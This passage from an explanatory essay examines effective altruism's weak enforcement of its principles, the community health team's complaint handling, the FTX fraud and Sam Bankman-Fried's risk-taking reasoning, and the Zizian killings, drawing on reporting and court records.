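If a year's delay lost 4 units instead of 2, waiting would be worth only 4.8 and the movement should launch at once. Waiting also has no benefit if nobody learns anything from the trial. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have a consistent reason to recruit faster than the Centre's early advice would suggest.

Only one of the four collapses that rebecca_baron describes, dilution, comes from growing carelessly. In "attrition", people leave faster than recruits replace them, because they burn out, change their minds or reach a new stage of life. In "sequestration", leaders pay so much attention to the most promising people that everyone else leaves. The leaders then lose most of their future recruits, along with the less committed people who might have told them they were wrong. In "distraction", the community becomes absorbed in its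 own theories, gossip and social life. Isolation makes sequestration and distraction more likely, and the post's main recommendation is to seek out well-informed critics instead of just being open to criticism.

Outsiders have accused the movement of insularity more harshly. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports accusations of cult-like behaviour. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that a movement founded to help distant strangers increasingly gives its money to other effective altruists. Wider recruitment would help by bringing in people whose friends and income don't depend on the movement and who can more easily object.

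Selective recruitment also depends on recruiters being able to recognise promising people. A commenter on the 2019 post cites research in which work-sample tests correlated with job performance at only about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. A movement that took only the top scorers would therefore turn away many of its best potential members, and judging character is probably no easier than predicting job performance.

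Fast growth brings in more newcomers whom nobody knows well, and such a person is more likely to become a lone attacker without anyone noticing. Slow growth tends to keep the circle closed, which makes fraud and abuse easier for trusted insiders. In 2019 another commenter asked what a fraud at one of the main organisations would do to effective altruism, and rebecca_baron replied that the movement had enough separate centres to survive one scandal, but that a scandal involving several organisations could be much more dangerous. The collapse of FTX three years later tested that prediction.

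The movement survived. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with the Centre's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025, and that the Centre did not lower its standards to grow. It had aimed for 7.5–10%. Its progress report, *Building sustainable momentum*, reports that its staff grew from 42 to 66. If participation grows by 25% in a year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up a fifth of participants, which experienced members could probably manage. Growth took effort away from other work. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a departing staff member recalls starting 2025 with plans to build the forum's community, then switching to growth instead, with mixed feelings.

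### Principles that nobody enforces

Choosing how fast to grow does not address misconduct by existing members. In 2016, volunteers spent a lot of time documenting misconduct by an organisation that presented itself as part of effective altruism. Afterwards, one of the movement's founders argued that leaving such cases to whoever was willing to speak up was slow, unpleasant and likely to be unfair. The founder proposed principles for the whole movement to agree on and a panel to judge violations and make recommendations.

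Other members feared that a panel would have too much power, that nobody would agree on the principles, and that an official doctrine would make the movement rigid. The founder gave way, and in 2017 the Centre published the principles as its own understanding of effective altruism and invited others to adopt them. They cover commitment to others, a scientific mindset, openness, integrity and a collaborative spirit. Nine organisations signed, including 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute. A small panel did form, but its task was to advise the Centre on the Centre's own decisions. According to the founder, only community norms enforce the principles, and this was meant partly to guard against rigidity.

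One reader complained that the movement had wasted its best chance to protect itself, since judging clear cases of dishonesty would not have required defining a true effective altruist. That seems right, because a panel could have judged whether an organisation had lied without deciding which causes counted. It would still have had no power over anyone who ignored it.

The lack of an explicit rule against violence is also a weakness in the wording. Another reader asked for a principle against doing massive harm, and a third thought the principle of commitment to others already covered it. But someone planning an attack to save humanity may think they are following the principle of commitment to others, since it calls for significant personal action to benefit others. The principle of integrity is more useful because it calls for following the rules of conduct that allow communities to thrive,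 whatever someone thinks a particular act would achieve.

*The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, which came out of a fellowship at the Centre, explains why someone who cares only about results should still keep such rules. Trust is like a shared water supply. Each person may gain by polluting it a little, but everyone loses if they all do. Someone who breaks a norm damages that trust, risks their own reputation, and harms the reputation of any community they belong to. The community's reputation is usually worth far more than theirs. The paper responds to naive consequentialism, which judges an act only by its estimated results, without allowing for one's own errors or for the value of rules against lying, theft and violence.

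The article recommends unusually strict standards of humility, honesty, helpfulness and cooperation in discussion. One of its examples is GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose two founders promoted it online while hiding their connection to it. When they were found out, they apologised publicly and notified every existing donor. The article concludes that the deception did more harm than any donations it gained could have made up for, and that the founders' candour afterwards limited the damage.

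This reasoning persuades people who expect to keep working with others for years, but it is weaker for someone who expects never to get caught, or who thinks the world will end before a bad reputation matters. The best answer to such people is that they should be less sure of these predictions, since the article reports that people who feel 90% confident are right less than half the time.

### How the community health team works

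The Centre's community health team deals with harm between individuals. In 2022 it had five staff, two of whom handled most complaints. One of them, Julia Wise (2022), described the process in detail in *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*.

People can complain through an online form, anonymously or by name, or approach a member of the team. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Contact our team* page asks anonymous complainants to leave a way to reply, because the team may not be able to do much otherwise. Local organisers and grantmakers also bring cases. Wise asks the complainant for permission to speak to the accused, then gives the accused a chance to respond. The two people usually agree on the basic facts but disagree about what they mean. Sometimes the process leads to an apology or clears up a misunderstanding, and sometimes Wise remains unsure what happened.

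The team can advise someone on how to behave better, keep them out of the Centre's events, pass a warning to local groups, employers and funders, or, very rarely, warn the public. *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023) points out that the team has no power over anyone else's events. It also cannot tell a local organiser what to do. It does not screen everyone in advance, and Wise warns members against assuming that anyone has checked the people they meet.

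The post summarises a year of cases from about 2021. Wise counts 19, although the list has 20 entries. In three of them, the team excluded someone from conferences or helped to remove them from an online group. In the most serious of these, the person had deliberately endangered another member and sent threatening messages, which written correspondence appeared to confirm. Three more cases involved advice to funders. In four, the team took no action or declined to help, and the remaining ten mostly led to conversations, apologies or advice to organisers. None of the summaries describes a suspected financial fraud, though the list covers the year before FTX collapsed.

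These are small numbers for a movement of thousands, and Wise did not think effective altruism was much worse or better than other communities. But the numbers include only what people were willing to report. The team's response also depended heavily on the victim's wishes. One person who had committed a sexual assault years earlier stayed in the community because the victim wanted that, and the team could only warn the offender that it would tell others about any further violation.

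As the team grew, it spent more time looking for neglected problems across the movement, and from 2022 to 2025 its name included "special projects". According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions*, by 2026 the team had gone back to its original name, Wise was its manager, and three people were the main contacts for complaints. The team also advises on risky projects, such as career programmes for high-school students, so its work now covers some well-meant mistakes as well as misconduct.

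### Secrecy, fairness and conflicts of interest

The hardest cases are those where the complainant does not want the accused to know that anyone has complained. Wise describes "Steve", a composite of several real people. A former partner found him intimidating, and other people in a city where he used to live reported pushy behaviour. When he applied to a conference, Wise refused him and could not tell him why. He had no chance to answer the accusations, and had to explain his absence to friends who wondered what he had done.

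One critic replied that Wise greatly understated the harm done by acting on one-sided accounts, and that the team should use secret accusations with immense restraint, if at all. Wise accepts that such restrictions are unfair when the accusation is false, but argues that private restrictions do less damage than public ones, and that if the team exposed one complainant, others would stop coming forward.

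The team's own cases give the critic some support. Wise says that hearing from the accused sometimes considerably changes how a case looks. One rumour that had reached a grantmaker proved to be about something fairly minor, and in another case the accuser seemed more at fault than the accused. The same must be true of some people who never get to reply. Occasionally keeping someone out of a conference by mistake is tolerable, particularly after several independent complaints, but a private warning to an employer can end someone's career and should require better evidence.

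Confidentiality can also protect people who have done wrong. The Centre for Effective Altruism gives a hypothetical example in which "Ben" privately tells the team that he lied on an application to an outside grantmaker. If the team has no other source, it will talk to Ben but take no further action. This rule may make people more willing to confess, but it leaves the grantmaker trusting someone who deceived it. In 2022 Wise refused to break a complainant's confidence even for the good of the community. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) allows exceptions for legal reasons and risks of serious danger, so the team can now pass on a report of threatened violence.

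Some members have found the team a great help. In *My experience with the Community Health team*, a member who contacted it in 2021, at age 21 and while attending their first effective altruism conference, says the team's existence makes them happier to be part of the movement.

The team's independence is harder to defend, because the Centre employs the people who may have to investigate its leaders, its funders or their own friends. Under the current rules, a staff member with a personal conflict of interest tries to pass the case to a colleague. If the complaint concerns a senior manager or major funder, the team consults the Centre's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as an outside opinion. The leadership may therefore have a say in cases that involve its own members.

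A case inside the Centre showed how this could go wrong. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) reports that a colleague circulated a document in November 2024 that included a sexualised account of a rape Fran had suffered outside work. At least 11 of about 50 employees eventually had access to it. Fran contacted the community health team, which, as she understands it, tried to step in, but the Centre told it to leave the matter to human resources. Nothing happened for nine months, until she made a formal complaint. An outside lawyer found that the document was harassment. After she resigned and appealed, a second outside investigator found that it was sexual harassment under British law and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

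Zachary Robinson, the Centre's chief executive, who had received the document himself, apologised and admitted that the Centre had made substantial mistakes. He said staff had concentrated on the part of the document where the colleague complained about work, and had failed to recognise the harm in the rest. The colleague left, and the Centre hired a new human resources manager and began training staff. The Centre employed everyone involved and had all the power it needed, so the movement's lack of central authority does not explain why the people who read the document did not act.

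### Why control weakens with time

In September 2026, by contrast, the Centre could not prevent a decision it strongly opposed. Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform for projects, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had served a prison sentence for her part in the FTX fraud. She had already worked there for two months under the name "Carol". *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) explains that Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, believed in second chances and needed skilled staff, and that Ellison had already built a tool that found errors in the charity's financial records. Chen admitted that the false name had compromised Manifund's transparency.

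Robinson replied that "nobody runs EA" and that Manifund was free to choose its staff. But he called the hiring a unilateral decision that used up trust belonging to everyone, and said the Centre would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as a recruiting booth at its conferences. Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* reported that Chen openly wondered whether the hiring might force Manifund to close. So the Centre's disapproval can put pressure on an organization, at least when donors and partners share it. In this case it came too late to affect the decision, and it was effective because Manifund depended on the community's goodwill.

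Fewer people depend on that goodwill as a movement ages. Some early figures become powerful and stop using its name. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was prominent in effective altruism's early days but now denies any link, according to eNCA. People can keep personal ties to the movement after they drop the name. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Amodei has signed a pledge to give away at least 10% of his income, and that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in early 2026. But the Centre can hardly hold someone to the movement's principles once they say they don't belong to it.

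Local groups also become more independent. Since 2018 the Centre has given grants to pay for professional organisers in some cities and countries. *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* explains that in 2026 the Centre moved decisions about these grants to EA Funds, a grantmaker it had absorbed the year before. Groups that receive this money have a reason to listen to the Centre, but a volunteer group doesn't need a grant and can call itself an effective altruism group without one.

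Funding used to be a stronger means of control because so much of it came from one source. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, once paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and a substantial part of the budgets of two of its funds. Few people will criticise a funder they cannot replace, which is unhealthy, but when funding is this concentrated, one funder's careful refusal can stop a bad project.

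That may soon change, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer estimated in early 2026 at about $37.8 billion in total, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had donated in its entire history. The company's employees will also have money to give. More donors would make good but unpopular projects easier to fund and make it safer to criticise any one donor. They would also bring back the unilateralist's curse, because a project's founder could keep applying after a careful funder turned them down, until another funder said yes.

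## Sam Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruists had already seen what can happen when a lot of new money arrives quickly. They recruited Sam Bankman-Fried as a student, suggested his career and praised his willingness to take risks. In early 2022 he was in his twenties, had a fortune in the tens of billions of dollars and planned to give nearly all of it away. 80,000 Hours described him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (longtermists give great weight to the distant future). By the end of the year his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was bankrupt and he faced criminal charges.

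### How the movement recruited him

Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill in 2013, while studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, persuaded him that he could do more good by taking a highly paid job in finance and donating the money. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". A trader who donates $250,000 a year can pay five charity workers $50,000 each instead of being one.

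After a few years at a trading firm, Bankman-Fried founded his own, Alameda Research, in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investigation published before his trial, describes Alameda as an effective altruist project from the start. The founders planned to donate half the profits, and nearly all the early staff belonged to the movement, as did two important backers. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major AI safety donor, lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

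People who knew the firm told TIME that raising nearly as much elsewhere would have taken months and that the terms would have been worse. A trader in his mid-twenties would normally have to convince sceptical strangers before handling $100 million, but shared ideals let Bankman-Fried skip much of that.

### The 2018 dispute at Alameda

Within months, Alameda's managers had lost confidence in Bankman-Fried. Naia Bouscal, one of its engineers, said the firm didn't know how much money it had and couldn't account for all its trades. Other colleagues accused Bankman-Fried of concealing dangerous shortcuts, having inappropriate relationships with subordinates, and registering himself as sole owner after agreeing to keep only 40% of the company.

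In early April 2018, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried in a Berkeley conference room. They had prepared a document accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out if he resigned, and said they would leave if he didn't. He refused the next day, and all four left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three influential people: MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's foundation; and Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder. TIME's sources say leaders played down the warnings or treated them as one person's word against another's. Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, but the Centre did not tell TIME why.

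None of the people who raised concerns claimed to know of a crime, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after the critics had left. An employee who quit in the same walkout gives a milder account in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. The former employee writes that Bankman-Fried was a bad manager and that Alameda made less money in those months than it would have by holding bitcoin. But the employee also writes that Bankman-Fried paid for shares he had promised without a signed contract, and let the employee tell job candidates not to join.

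A rough calculation suggests how much the walkout should have counted. Suppose that one founder in 100 would commit a large fraud, and that such walkouts are ten times as common at those founders' companies as at others. After a walkout, the chance that the founder would commit a large fraud rises from 1% to about 9%. That is easily enough to justify examining the accounts before taking millions of dollars from the founder or holding him up as an example, though not enough to justify accusing anyone.

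Nobody in the movement had that job. The Centre's community health team had no authority over a private company, and one early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing discouraged people who hoped to work for effective altruist organisations from criticising him. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" That endorsement was unwise given the 2018 evidence, even though the evidence was too weak to predict a fraud.

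### The case for very large risks

Bankman-Fried spoke openly about his attitude to risk. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that the benefits of doing good do not shrink as someone does more of it, and that the world could usefully absorb at least $100 billion in donations. He concluded that a donor should aim for enormous successes and accept a high chance of failure. When he started FTX, he thought it had a 20% chance of succeeding, and he was the most optimistic person at the company. He went ahead because he thought the business might be worth about a billion dollars even after allowing for the likelihood of failure.

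The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, largely agreed. He said it would be madness for an ordinary person to stake $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, since a second $10 billion would hardly improve their life, but that it was "not so crazy" for an altruist. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion* quotes the interview's promotional text, which called it "totally rational" to choose a 10% chance of donating $15 billion, worth $1.5 billion on average, over a certain donation of $1 billion. Wiblin later explained that "totally rational" had referred to thinking in terms of expected value, and that complete indifference to risk makes no sense for very large sums.

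Bankman-Fried said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected people with his approach to be over-represented among both the most and the least successful. A movement that celebrates its richest donors mainly sees the people who succeeded.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first questioned whether the second Earth would really double the value and how anyone could know the odds, but he accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

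The same bet with money shows why they disagreed. A player stakes everything each round, with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies the average result by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, a gain of 2%.

| Rounds played | Chance of having anything left | Amount left if every round is won | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 times the stake | 1.02 times the stake |
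| 2 | 26% | 4 times | 1.04 times |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 times | 1.10 times |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 times | 1.22 times |

After ten rounds, the player is 22% richer on average. One player in 840 wins every round and ends up with 1,024 times the original stake, while the other 839 end up with nothing. Someone who cares only about the average should keep playing, even though ruin becomes nearly certain.

A more cautious player could stake only 2% of their money each time. They would gain just 0.4% on average over ten rounds, but even ten losses in a row would leave them with about 82% of their starting money. They could also keep using a small advantage for as long as it lasted.

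### What the bet leaves out when the money belongs to others

Suppose an exchange secretly stakes $10 billion of its customers' deposits on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it all. If it wins, it returns the deposits and gives the $10 billion profit to charity. On average, the charities gain $5.1 billion and the customers lose $4.9 billion, for a net gain of $0.2 billion. Someone who considered only the total would take the bet, even though the customers could only lose from it, never agreed to it, and in most cases would have refused.

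The calculation also treats the odds as known. If the true chance of winning were 49% instead of 51%, every round would lose 2% on average. Nobody can estimate the prospects of a cryptocurrency investment to within two percentage points, and a person who badly wants to invest will probably guess too high. Finally, the calculation omits the harm to others when the bet fails, including charities that have hired staff and the movement associated with the donations.

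Judge Lewis Kaplan made a similar connection when he sentenced Bankman-Fried in 2024. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a courtroom report in which Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried was willing to toss a coin for the survival of life on earth and that the funds "were not his to use".

### Gifts to AI safety and the fraud behind them

Bankman-Fried gave mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead led. TIME reports that the fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months of 2022. About $33 million of this went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Reducing the danger from advanced AI was one of the fund's main aims. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, and FTX's bankruptcy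 administrators later went to court to seek information about the money.

Bankman-Fried invested a much larger sum in the AI company Anthropic. Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried’s bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction* puts his stake at $500 million. It was the kind of bet he recommended, and its value eventually reached between $1 billion and $1.4 billion.

FTX's customers thought the exchange was keeping their deposits safe. Judge Barrington Parker (2026) set out the trial evidence for the federal appeals court in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. Alameda, which Bankman-Fried also controlled, was FTX's largest customer. It had an ordinary business reason for a line of credit, since it constantly offered to buy and sell on the exchange so that others could trade easily. But Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built secret privileges into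 the exchange's software that let Alameda withdraw without limit and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. Some of the money customers thought they were depositing at FTX went into Alameda's bank account.

When cryptocurrency prices crashed, Alameda's net worth fell from over $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders wanted their money back. Caroline Ellison, who then ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. He also spent customers' money on unrelated investments, political donations and property, while assuring the public that customers' money was safe.

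On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw. FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, and some grantees were left without money they had counted on.

At least three senior colleagues knew that something was badly wrong. Wang testified that he knew it was wrong to use customers' funds. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, said he had wanted to resign because he was becoming party to something "heinously criminal". Ellison said that working under Bankman-Fried had made her more willing to lie and steal. Her testimony suggests that his company made at least one other recruit more dangerous, whatever Bankman-Fried himself was like when effective altruists recruited him.

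### The conviction and the appeals

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023. The charges were wire fraud (fraud that uses electronic communications) against customers and lenders, and conspiracies to commit wire fraud, securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. In March 2024, Judge Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

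On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that FTX and Alameda had always owned enough to repay everyone, and that Kaplan had unfairly stopped him from proving it. He had already told the jury that he believed Alameda could repay the money, and that his biggest mistake was failing to appoint a risk management team. The appeals court rejected the argument on 12 June 2026. Parker wrote that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it, so the later value of his investments was irrelevant. The court relied on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that people who lie to obtain money commit fraud even if they don't intend the victim to end up poorer. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the court also found the forfeiture constitutional.

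Customers eventually got their money back with interest, partly thanks to the Anthropic stake. But the bankruptcy court valued their claims at November 2022 prices, so those who had held bitcoin missed its later rise, and customers waited years for money they had expected to withdraw in minutes. It also makes practical sense that a good outcome is not a legal defense, because otherwise anyone holding deposits would have a reason to gamble with them.

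His other attempts have also failed or remain undecided. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026 (White, *No new trial for Sam Bankman-Fried*). He applied for a presidential pardon in the same week that he lost the appeal (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). He requested the type of pardon meant for people who have completed their sentences, which would restore rights such as voting but would not release him early (White, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*). In September he asked the Supreme Court to overturn both the conviction and the forfeiture, and the Court was due to decide by the end of 2026 whether to hear the case (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026).

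### Rules against naive consequentialism

A naive consequentialist would approve of a fraud whenever its estimated benefits exceeded its estimated harms. Most utilitarians reject this way of deciding because people who follow it tend to produce worse results than people who keep ordinary promises.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, argued in a series of essays in 2008, including *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* and *Ethical Injunctions*, that evolution has given people minds that readily find unselfish reasons for taking power. He therefore considered it suspect when someone concludes that cheating would serve the common good, even if every step towards that conclusion seems sound. His remedy was an "ethical injunction", a rule that a person keeps even when they feel sure that breaking it would be right. He also took up the philosophical question of whether to kill one person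 if that were the only way to save five, and answered that a human being can never be certain enough that it is the only way.

A founder's feeling sure that a fraud would do more good than harm is poor evidence that it would. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 opportunities for fraud would do more good than harm, and that a founder recognises all of these but also mistakes a tenth of the harmful ones for good ones. Of every 1,000 opportunities, 118 will look good to the founder, but only 20 of those will be good and the other 98 will be harmful. If the founder acts on every opportunity that looks good, about five in six of the resulting frauds will do harm. A founder who never commits fraud misses the 20 good opportunities but avoids the 98 harmful ones.

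In a September 2022 forum post, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky gave a different warning. He warned that someone determined to maximise one thing will sacrifice everything else to it, which is dangerous when nobody can say exactly what "the most good" means. He thought effective altruism worked tolerably well because most of its members were more moderate than its central idea, and he wanted them to stay that way. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner to celebrate, had also warned a month earlier about people who did harm while believing they were doing good.

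After FTX collapsed, leaders stated the rule much more bluntly. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that MacAskill condemned what had happened and said Bankman-Fried had not lived by the movement's morals. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the title of a post that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable. Hubinger wanted the community to say so without exceptions, so that nobody with a similar opportunity could think other members would secretly approve.

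### Why the earlier warnings did not prevent the fraud

Karnofsky's post came too late, because Alameda had already repaid lenders with customers' money that summer. The 2008 essays were available from the start, but they could have restrained Bankman-Fried only if he had accepted their argument. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing did not work. If so, he already knew the standard argument against what he did and had rejected it.

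Bankman-Fried may not have been sincere about ethics at all. In messages to a Vox journalist a few days after the bankruptcy, he agreed that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front. Ordinary ambition, or fear of losing his company, could explain much of the fraud without any moral theory. In that case, better moral arguments would not have helped much, but an independent board or a thorough audit might have stopped him whatever his motives were.

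Members of the movement also received conflicting advice. They could read warnings about maximisation in the same year that 80,000 Hours presented Bankman-Fried's approach as a model. Unlike the warnings, which were general, the praise came with a famous example and hundreds of millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours withdrew its endorsement on 17 November 2022.

The fraud also grew out of ordinary business. Alameda had a legitimate reason to borrow from FTX, and each increase in its borrowing may have felt like a small extension of the last. A rule against theft clearly forbids robbing a bank, but it is harder to apply when a credit line grows too large and the borrower is sure of repaying it. Precise rules, such as keeping customers' deposits in separate accounts, leave less room for self-deception.

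By the time colleagues understood what was happening, some of them had committed crimes too. Any one of those insiders could have exposed the fraud alone, but doing so would have meant confessing to their own crimes.

### Could recruiting do more harm than good?

In January 2023, Josh Morrison argued in *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* (joshcmorrison, 2023) that FTX would probably not have existed without effective altruist institutions, so they may have helped to cause about $8 billion in damage. Morrison thought FTX had revealed a kind of harm that supporters had overlooked. Morrison therefore saw more than a 10% chance that recruiting people into effective altruism did more harm than good overall, and concluded that funders should stop assuming it was worthwhile. Morrison did not claim that the movement's ideas made an existing company more likely to commit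 fraud, or that this one disaster outweighed all the good that recruitment had done.

Morrison also identified a dangerous way of comparing benefits and harms. Effective altruists often assume they can buy a year of healthy life for about $100, whereas the US government is willing to spend roughly $100,000. If both figures are right, a dollar given to the movement does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent by the government. Taking $500 from the public to gain $1 for the movement would then look worthwhile. By the same arithmetic, the Future Fund's $160 million in grants would be worth $160 billion of other people's money, 20 times the amount missing from FTX. Morrison thought the movement had a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to do good, but admitted that forbidding every risk of harm would stop almost any ambitious project.

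The post recommended public targets for recruitment projects, separate accounts for money spent on the movement and money spent on helping people, and closer links between recruitment and practical work. It also suggested funding community projects for a limited time, then requiring them to find outside donors, who would be less inclined to overrate them.

Morrison supported reforms that Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher and critic of the movement, had proposed before the collapse, such as protection for whistleblowers. Cremer replied that the reforms might have led someone to speak up, or fewer people to accept the money, and that they would reduce other risks, but did not claim that they would have stopped this fraud. Cremer had discussed them with MacAskill and followed up by email, but said that MacAskill was busy and passed the matter to colleagues, and that nobody got back in touch. Another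 reader, Lukas Gloor, objected to Cremer's view that outsiders could demand explanations from a group just because it wanted to help everyone. Gloor argued that this would penalise people who try to improve the world, while those who do nothing would not have to explain themselves. But Gloor conceded that communists had also claimed to be rescuing a broken world, and that it was reasonable to examine the integrity of any such group as it gained influence.

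Morrison's claim about causes is the strongest part of the argument, since effective altruists supplied Alameda's founders, early staff and starting capital. The $8 billion estimate of the harm is weaker. It may be too high, because customers eventually recovered money, and without FTX some might have lost it at another badly run exchange. But it also leaves out the damage to innocent people, such as grantees and members embarrassed by the scandal. The chance of "more than 10%" is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is enough to justify checking the largest recruits and donors carefully, because the harm from one of them can outweigh years of ordinary work.

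### Inquiries, reforms and the return to growth

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its ties to FTX. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud, but people who had received the 2018 warnings should be held to a higher standard than not knowing about a crime. The charity published only a short summary of the investigation in 2024, and some members complained that the movement had never properly examined why its leaders had trusted Bankman-Fried for so long. Effective Ventures also agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

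MacAskill and Beckstead left the boards of Effective Ventures. The charity recruited new trustees, tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, and began checking large donors more carefully. It also decided to break itself up, so that each of its projects could have its own board. Julia Wise of the community health team worked with two colleagues on reforms for the wider movement. They published advice for charity boards and guidance on raising concerns, but other organisations did not have to follow either.

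Donor checks may prove the most useful of these changes, because they don't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous personality. The former Alameda employee who replied to TIME favoured checking by default, without waiting for warning signs. Even routine checks can miss problems if they don't cover the right things. FTX had passed audits, but a commenter on the employee's post pointed out that the auditors had not examined its internal controls. Large investors had also put money in, and a charity with a small staff could easily have assumed that they had examined FTX more closely than they had. Before relying on a very large gift, a charity could at least ask who holds the donor's money, who sits on the board of the donor's company and why former partners left.

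Effective altruism has since recovered in numbers. In his introduction to a February 2026 interview with MacAskill, Wiblin reports that effective giving grew by 40–50% in a year to about $1.8 billion. More than 10,000 people have now pledged to give away at least 10% of their income. We can't answer Morrison's question from these figures, because a movement can gain members and donors whether or not its past recruitment did more good than harm.

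## The Zizians and the rationalist community

The Zizians were a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota, who came to California to work on the dangers of AI and then fell out bitterly with the rationalist community. Unlike Bankman-Fried, who was at the centre of effective altruism when he did his damage, they had neither the movement's trust nor its money. Six people died in incidents linked to the group between November 2022 and January 2025. Prosecutors have charged five people over those deaths, but have not yet proved their allegations at a trial.

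### From AI safety workshops to a protest

LaSota studied computer engineering in Alaska and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. She attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking and introduced many people to AI safety. She started a blog about her theories of morality, the mind and decision-making. For a time she and a few friends lived on boats, partly to avoid the area's high rents.

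LaSota came to believe that both the Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, were corrupt. In November 2019 she and three others, including Emma Borhanian and Alexander Leatham, blocked the entrance to a retreat in Sonoma County where the Center was holding a reunion for past workshop attendees. They wore masks and robes, and in their leaflets they accused the two organisations of misconduct, including discrimination against transgender women. Police arrested all four.

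The Sonoma County case against Leatham was still causing problems five years later. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) describes attempts to disqualify the judges and frequent disruptions at hearings, in that case and a later one.

After the protest, rationalist organisers kept the group out of their events. In August 2022 someone reported that LaSota had fallen from a boat in San Francisco Bay. The Coast Guard searched for her and an obituary appeared, but she was alive. For some months, people who had worried about her influence had reason to think it had ended.

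### Six deaths in just over two years

By 2022 several members of the group were living in converted box trucks in Vallejo, California, on land they rented from Curtis Lind. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors say Borhanian, Leatham and Suri Dao were facing eviction when they attacked Lind that November. Lind was badly wounded, but he drew a gun, killed Borhanian and wounded Leatham.

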